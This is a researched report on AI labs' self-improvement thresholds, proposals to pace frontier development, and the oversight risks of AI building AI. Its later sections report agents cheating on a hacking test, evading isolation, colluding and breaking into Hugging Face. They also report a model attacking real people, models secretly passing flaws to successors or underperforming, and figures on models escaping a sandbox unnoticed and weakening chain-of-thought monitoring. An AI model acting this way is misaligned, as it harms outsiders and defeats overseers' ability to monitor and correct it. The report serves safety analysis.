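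Anthropic set a lower threshold, a doubling of progress due to AI. Under its July 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company meets the threshold if it either observes or expects that speed-up. A lab whose progress had tripled because of AI would be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's fivefold one, so the two companies could give the public opposite impressions of the same evidence.

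Anthropic announced on November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, that it had met the threshold. The announcement appeared in an amended securities filing for its share offering. The company based it on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had seen current models do.

METR's figures are compatible with that distinction, since they imply that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, less than a doubling. But METR also thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. The wording mainly affects what readers of the filing conclude about Anthropic's existing models. It doesn't change whether Anthropic has met the threshold, because the policy treats expected and observed speed-ups alike.

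Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of 2025, also has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. The cost condition is useful, and OpenAI's definition lacks it. An agent that could replace a research team at a hundred times the cost would be a scientific milestone, but Google could not afford to run thousands of copies.

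DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has been more cautious than OpenAI about the self-improvement loop. In a discussion with Anthropic's Dario Amodei at Davos in January 2026, he treated it as an open question whether the loop could work without a person involved.

### Other companies

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly, but he gave no target. The Chinese company MiniMax went further in March 2026 by estimating how much of one research team's workflow its M2.7 model could handle.

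Some organisations exist to pursue self-improvement, among them the start-up Recursive Superintelligence and the RSI Lab of Sakana AI, a Japanese company. Their existence is good evidence of their founders' aims but no evidence that they are close to achieving them.

### What happened when OpenAI paused

OpenAI promises to respond to unacceptable risks, including by slowing or stopping work on systems it can't adequately safeguard. It has acted on that promise once. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service in which its models train. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Other work resumed sooner under tighter controls.

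On August 7, early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

Those three percentages imply that total GPU use fell by just over 2%. If Astra-class work had used 100 GPUs, it lost about 59, and other models gained about 50. That gain was 17.2% of what the other models had been using, so they started with about 290 GPUs, and the total fell from about 390 to 381. Researchers had found other uses for most of the chips.

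OpenAI draws the same conclusion and says that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to computing power that new controls free up. The restriction may still have been worthwhile, because its purpose was to contain one model. But limiting a single model looks like a weak way to slow a company's research. The data cover only one week, and a longer restriction might have slowed research more.

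### Amodei's speed limit

In June, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would achieve much less, mostly changing who was in front. A credible joint pause would need several well-funded labs in more than one country, and agreement on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Compliance would be hard to check because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

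By autumn, Amodei was arguing for slowing down without waiting for such an agreement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, dates the first part of Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to September. The essay proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed itself to the first step.

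AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes an open letter calling for an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project takes this to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability appear in a given jurisdiction. Pacing can include a pause but doesn't require one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Until then, Amodei wants legislation that provides for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a wider power to pace the frontier. Under such legislation,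 governments could block the release, training or even internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

The speed limit is the part of Amodei's proposal that directly targets a closed loop. Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used AI for years to filter data or make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other is the closed loop, which Amodei calls "full RSI". Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of it and that any company that tried it would be acting dangerously. To draw a line between the two, Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones.

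If each generation must help to build the next, a 90-day wait limits a runaway loop to four generations a year, and a 60-day wait limits it to six, even if building takes no time. But a company could wait 90 days and then let the model do everything without human involvement, so the rule would slow full RSI without preventing it, unless people used the time to test the model and had the power to say no.

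The rule also needs a definition of "significantly more capable". A company that improved its model a little every week might argue that no single version qualified.

### Six weeks, or two to three days?

Anthropic has started to follow parts of this framework voluntarily. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

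Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what it and the waiting periods would achieve:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
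| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |

The two assessments of the six weeks measure different things. If a rival is three months behind, Anthropic loses half its lead in a six-week delay, which is a large commercial loss. But its other research continues during the delay. A run that starts in January can use methods that did not exist in November, so the resulting model recovers most of the lost time. OpenAI's August figures suggest that this can happen easily, since researchers there found other work for their chips within a week.

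A waiting period causes more delay because it recurs with each generation. Four generations with a 14-day wait each could add up to eight weeks, or less if older models can do useful work in the meantime. Lifland's estimate of four weeks for the later milestone is within that range.

The ranking of these measures is more reliable than the estimated number of days each would add. The estimates come from a model already based on the assumption that AI will speed up its own development. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high and thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. The estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait is based on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. If the rule covered only major releases, the delay would be shorter.

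### Is slowing down in one country enough?

Lifland supports most of Amodei's principles but disagrees about how much time safety requires. Amodei writes that with the right choices, people can make the risks of AI "very small", and says little about international coordination. Lifland expects that making them that small would take many years of slower development. By Amodei's estimate, American companies lead Chinese ones by at most 6 to 12 months, so the United States could not slow down for many years by itself without losing the lead. Lifland would try to negotiate an international slowdown and would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the offer is serious. If the talks failed, Lifland would resume as slowly as the race allowed.

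They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would avoid arguments about whether a given model is safe, and it would still apply if work moved to other models, as happened at OpenAI when one model was limited. But it would also slow research that poses no danger.

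Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the proposals, in which Anthropic tries to lead the field so that its safety practices spread to competitors through hiring and customers. Amodei accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate, so the strategy speeds up the race and adds too little safety in return. Mowshowitz does agree with Amodei that a federal law should let states go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm.

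### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

In September, Pachocki had called for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had common safety standards. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and wanted the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors and government agencies. In late November, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as the common measure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

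Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on November 30, the day Amodei's second essay appeared. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that wanting people to stay in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They propose two principles: labs should agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and a lab should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit.

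The proposal also addresses a risk that alignment research does not cover. Altman and Brockman write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and they want every frontier lab to make the same commitment.

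The limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grows and as people become more capable. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short comment on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, since a rule that stops a lab until it has shown adequate safeguards is a limit for as long as it holds. But Downes has a point about the missing details. Until the labs agree on a starting level, a standard of proof and someone to judge whether it has been met, the proposal does not rule out any particular model.

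Perplexity is a convenient measure because it is a single number that a lab can calculate soon after pretraining, but it can miss most of what makes a model capable. A limit based on perplexity after pretraining would have treated GPT-4o and the much more capable o3 as nearly equal. It could also encourage labs to put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, where the limit would not apply.

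Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's capability limits would constrain a closed loop in different ways, so a law could include both. A waiting period alone would let AI become arbitrarily capable, as long as labs observed the wait for each generation. If the law set only capability limits, a lab could automate all of its research and move as fast as it liked until it reached the next limit.

### What would count as missing the target?

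| Statement | Kind | What would count as failure | Who could tell today |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will have an automated researcher by March 2028 | Goal | Its agents still handle only well-defined tasks | OpenAI |
| AI development will become substantially automated | Anthropic's forecast | Capabilities level off and people keep most of the work | Anyone, from benchmarks and published usage data |
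| A doubling of progress due to AI needs stronger safeguards | Anthropic's threshold | Anthropic crosses it and doesn't say so | Anthropic and evaluators with internal access |
| New models wait 14 days before capabilities research | Anthropic's promise | Researchers use one sooner | Anthropic and evaluators with internal access |
| OpenAI will slow or stop if it can't safeguard a system | Promise | Work continues after OpenAI finds the risk unacceptable | OpenAI |

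The 14-day wait is the easiest of these to check, because it specifies an action and a number of days, and records of who used a model would show a violation. OpenAI's promise to stop is the hardest to check, because the company decides what counts as unacceptable. Its pause in July shows that it will accept some disadvantage after a serious incident, but not what it would do if the evidence were ambiguous and a competitor were about to release a better model.

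The labs also use measures of automation that can't be converted into one another. OpenAI defined its intern by the kind and length of task it can do, Anthropic measures the share of its research that Claude leads, and DeepMind asks whether AI could replace a whole team at a similar price. OpenAI could therefore truthfully announce an automated researcher in March 2028 while Anthropic, with equally good models, reported that almost none of its research was fully autonomous.

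OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to track their progress toward self-improvement publicly. It could start by publishing a test for its own target well before the deadline. The test could follow the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, which used unpublished papers, with their authors as judges. A useful version would set the number of questions, the budget and the amount of human help in advance, and report every attempt.

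## What are the dangers if AI builds AI with little human oversight?

Anthropic and OpenAI want to pace AI development partly because they fear losing control of systems that help build their own successors. This could happen even if no model sets out to deceive people. Suppose a company trains a model by grading its work, and the model learns to aim for high grades instead of good work. Nobody notices, because the two aims look the same on most tasks. The company then has the model write the training tasks and graders for its successor. Some of those graders reward work that only looks good, so the successor learns the same aim more strongly. People approve each step because they see scores rising.

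*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on AI that companies use internally, describes the feared result as technology that people can no longer understand, audit or control. Getting there takes several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Link in the chain | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People check less of the work | Demonstrated at some companies |
| A model learns an aim that nobody wanted | Demonstrated in tests and in real incidents |
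| The aim passes to the next model | Demonstrated only when researchers told a model to pass on a flaw |
| The aim becomes harder to detect | Demonstrated in tests; how often it matters in practice is unknown |
| Progress leaves too little time to respond | Speculative |

All five links have to hold for humans to lose control of AI over several generations, so breaking one would prevent that. The early links can also do harm by themselves.

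### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues describe the first link as a growing "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can increase the need because agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour, all of which someone should check. It can also reduce the oversight available, because researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot a mistake, and a company may employ fewer of them.

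The amount of work to check can grow quickly. Within one summer, OpenAI's agents went from working fewer hours than its research staff to working about three times as many. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns that oversight becomes empty once people's understanding falls below a critical level. They may still approve each change without understanding it.

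### Learning to please the grader

A reward-seeker is a model that aims for whatever it predicts the grader will reward. It is hard to recognise because graders usually reward what users want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is trying to please its grader or its users and developers. If researchers convince a model that its grader prefers a certain style of code, and the model starts to write in that style, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the model further on invented documents that stated as fact that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. They then observed which preference the model followed.

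They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often, which suggests that reinforcement learning itself strengthened the tendency. Companies give their released models safety training, so the result doesn't show how strong the tendency is in products. The tendency matters for automated research because an agent that mainly pursues a high score may produce results that look better than they are, as both models did in Epoch AI's main test of inventing a training method.

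### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got around the isolation, communicated with one another without permission, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of this.

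The agents were mainly trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating, but kept going because they misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test. Their break-in at Hugging Face did not improve their scores. One would expect reward-seekers to behave this way, and their behaviour caused real damage without any plan to escape human control.

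Some of the agents adopted goals that other agents had passed to them, while others recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to take part. A few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The incident was partly a failure to use controls that OpenAI already had. OpenAI had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, but it had not turned them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The tests also ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

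OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in response to this incident, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

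The agents had to break in to gain control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. In a closed loop, agents would need much of that access to do their jobs. Isolation would then offer less protection, and the company would have to rely more on the agents' aims and on its ability to notice misuse.

In another incident, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had to pause its riskiest hacking tests after agents acted against real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, often reasoned that these people were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. In replications of the test, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.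 They found similar results in models from other companies.

### Could a model pass on its flaws?

The middle of the chain has the least evidence. Zhou and Sehwag (2026), in *RSI Control*, secretly instructed six leading models to give a successor unwanted traits while doing ordinary training work, and every model succeeded in a substantial share of the tests. This shows that models can do so when told to, but it is weak evidence about whether a model would choose to. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of secretly underperforming.

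A flaw could also spread by accident, as in the example of the badly written graders. People have always made such mistakes when training models, but in a closed loop the system checking for the mistake might share it, since models tend to make similar errors.

### Is it getting harder to monitor models?

Developers can search a reasoning model's written thoughts, its "chain of thought", for signs of cheating. This works only if companies reward the outcome alone, because a model that is also punished for suspicious thoughts could learn to hide them. Pachocki describes this monitoring as OpenAI's main bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model largely to protect it from such pressure.

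In December 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor and that reinforcement learning had not materially changed this. By September 2026, Pachocki was writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can solve harder problems without writing any of it down.

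OpenAI researchers studied two of these changes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). Models that were better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could both make a model better at controlling what it wrote. A model with either ability isn't necessarily hiding anything. But a closed loop would probably depend heavily on AI-generated data, and since February 2026 OpenAI's models have been improving much faster at predicting text, so both abilities may well keep growing.

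AISI has tested models from several companies. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, reports the main results:

| What AISI tested | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
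| Hardest maths problem solved without written reasoning, in time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts that escaped a weak simulated sandbox without setting off an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

The 45% figure comes from AISI's test of a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning. AISI excluded the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting those, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

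Tests may also have become less informative about how a model behaves elsewhere. In 96% of the runs in one evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes a lot of reasoning or is hard to conceal. METR found no evidence that GPT-6 Astra had successfully tampered with its own reasoning. The results support the claim that monitoring is getting weaker, but they don't show that today's models routinely evade it.

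### Would people have time to respond?

In late May, an OpenAI team first saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. The alert that led to a full investigation came on July 19, about eight weeks after the team first saw the behavior.

If each generation of models takes a year to build, a flaw that goes unnoticed for eight weeks affects only a small part of one generation. If a closed loop produced a new generation every month, the flaw could reach almost two more generations in that time. The 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei has proposed would be just long enough to catch it. OpenAI's agents were conspicuous because they caused an outage and broke into another company, and better monitoring might have caught them much sooner. A slight bias in how a model grades its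 successor could take much longer to find.

Nobody knows whether generations will follow each other that quickly. Slow experiments and shortages of computing power and new ideas could all stop the loop from speeding up. That would give people more time to correct mistakes, but it would not remove the earlier links. The incident at OpenAI happened while people still set the company's research priorities.

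### Could automation make AI safer?

AI could also help close the oversight gap. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave detailed logs of their work, which makes it easier to audit than a person's. Companies can monitor agents continuously, which employees would not accept. As agents improve, they may also make fewer mistakes than people, and they could take over routine work to give researchers more time for oversight.

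Pachocki adds that progress in safety has often depended on more capable AI. For example, monitoring a chain of thought became possible only with reasoning models. OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's agents have reduced several known kinds of bad behaviour in small models.

The main difficulty is that safety is harder to measure than capability. Agents do best on tasks with a reliable score, and a model that hides its misbehaviour makes a safety score unreliable. Automated research could therefore improve safety but improve capability faster, leaving safety further behind.

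Organisations can also keep human checks or restore them. AISI resumed most of its testing by October, after it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its evaluations. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can stop important work when the evidence is clear. But both acted after their agents had already affected outsiders. An expensive pause would be harder to justify for a flaw that nobody has yet seen cause harm.

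### What do AI researchers think?

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The 25 participants are not a representative sample of AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They looked for people who had published on self-improvement or attended relevant workshops, and found ten of the 25 through recommendations and contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. People who worry about the subject were probably more likely to be asked and to agree. The result still shows that the concern is common among researchers who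 have thought about the question, including some who build these systems.

They disagreed about how fast progress would be, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. Company researchers see unpublished results, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress, so it is hard to say which group is better informed. The interviews took place before most of the evidence from 2026, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

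The researchers worried most often about the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. They disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments, but almost all favored more transparency.

### Why outsiders see so little

Field and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable coding and research systems to themselves. The detailed answers were more mixed. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on models that can meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on circumstances.

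A company that sells such a model helps its competitors and uses chips that its own researchers could have used. But companies need revenue and have to impress investors. They could meet both needs by selling a weaker version and keeping the best one for themselves.

The model behind most of the Hugging Face incident was internal, so rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not have covered it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* identifies this as a general weakness of rules tied to public release.

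Outsiders learned of the incident because it reached another company. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, no outsider would have known to ask about it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. OpenAI announced its role on July 21. Two days later, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the investigation was still under way, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI disclosed a good deal more on August 26, when it published a full technical report alongside an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

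Even when a company invites evaluators in, it may limit what they can publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence.

### What could companies report?

Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen measures of automation and its effects. Several of them concern oversight directly:

| Measure | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the most important choices |
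| What AI systems have permission to do | How much an agent could change without approval |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether anyone has time to check the agents' work |
| Later reviews of past oversight | How many errors got through |
| Incidents in which AI systems subverted controls | How often safeguards fail |
| Division of computing power | Whether safety research is keeping its share |

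The measures are most useful in combination. More AI involvement in important decisions might be harmless if the agents rarely make mistakes, but Chan and colleagues would be seriously concerned if the number of faults in the agents' work rose at the same time.

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly published figures on how much work agents do. They have published much less about how many errors get past review, although Anthropic's test of its automated reviewer on old bugs gives some indication. Reviewing past oversight takes the most effort, but it would show more about the danger than further data on agent hours.

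Because some of this information is commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish industry totals. Auditors could see more detail, and independent researchers could estimate staff numbers and computing power from public sources. Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide one company with unusually weak oversight, so a regulator would still need each company's figures.
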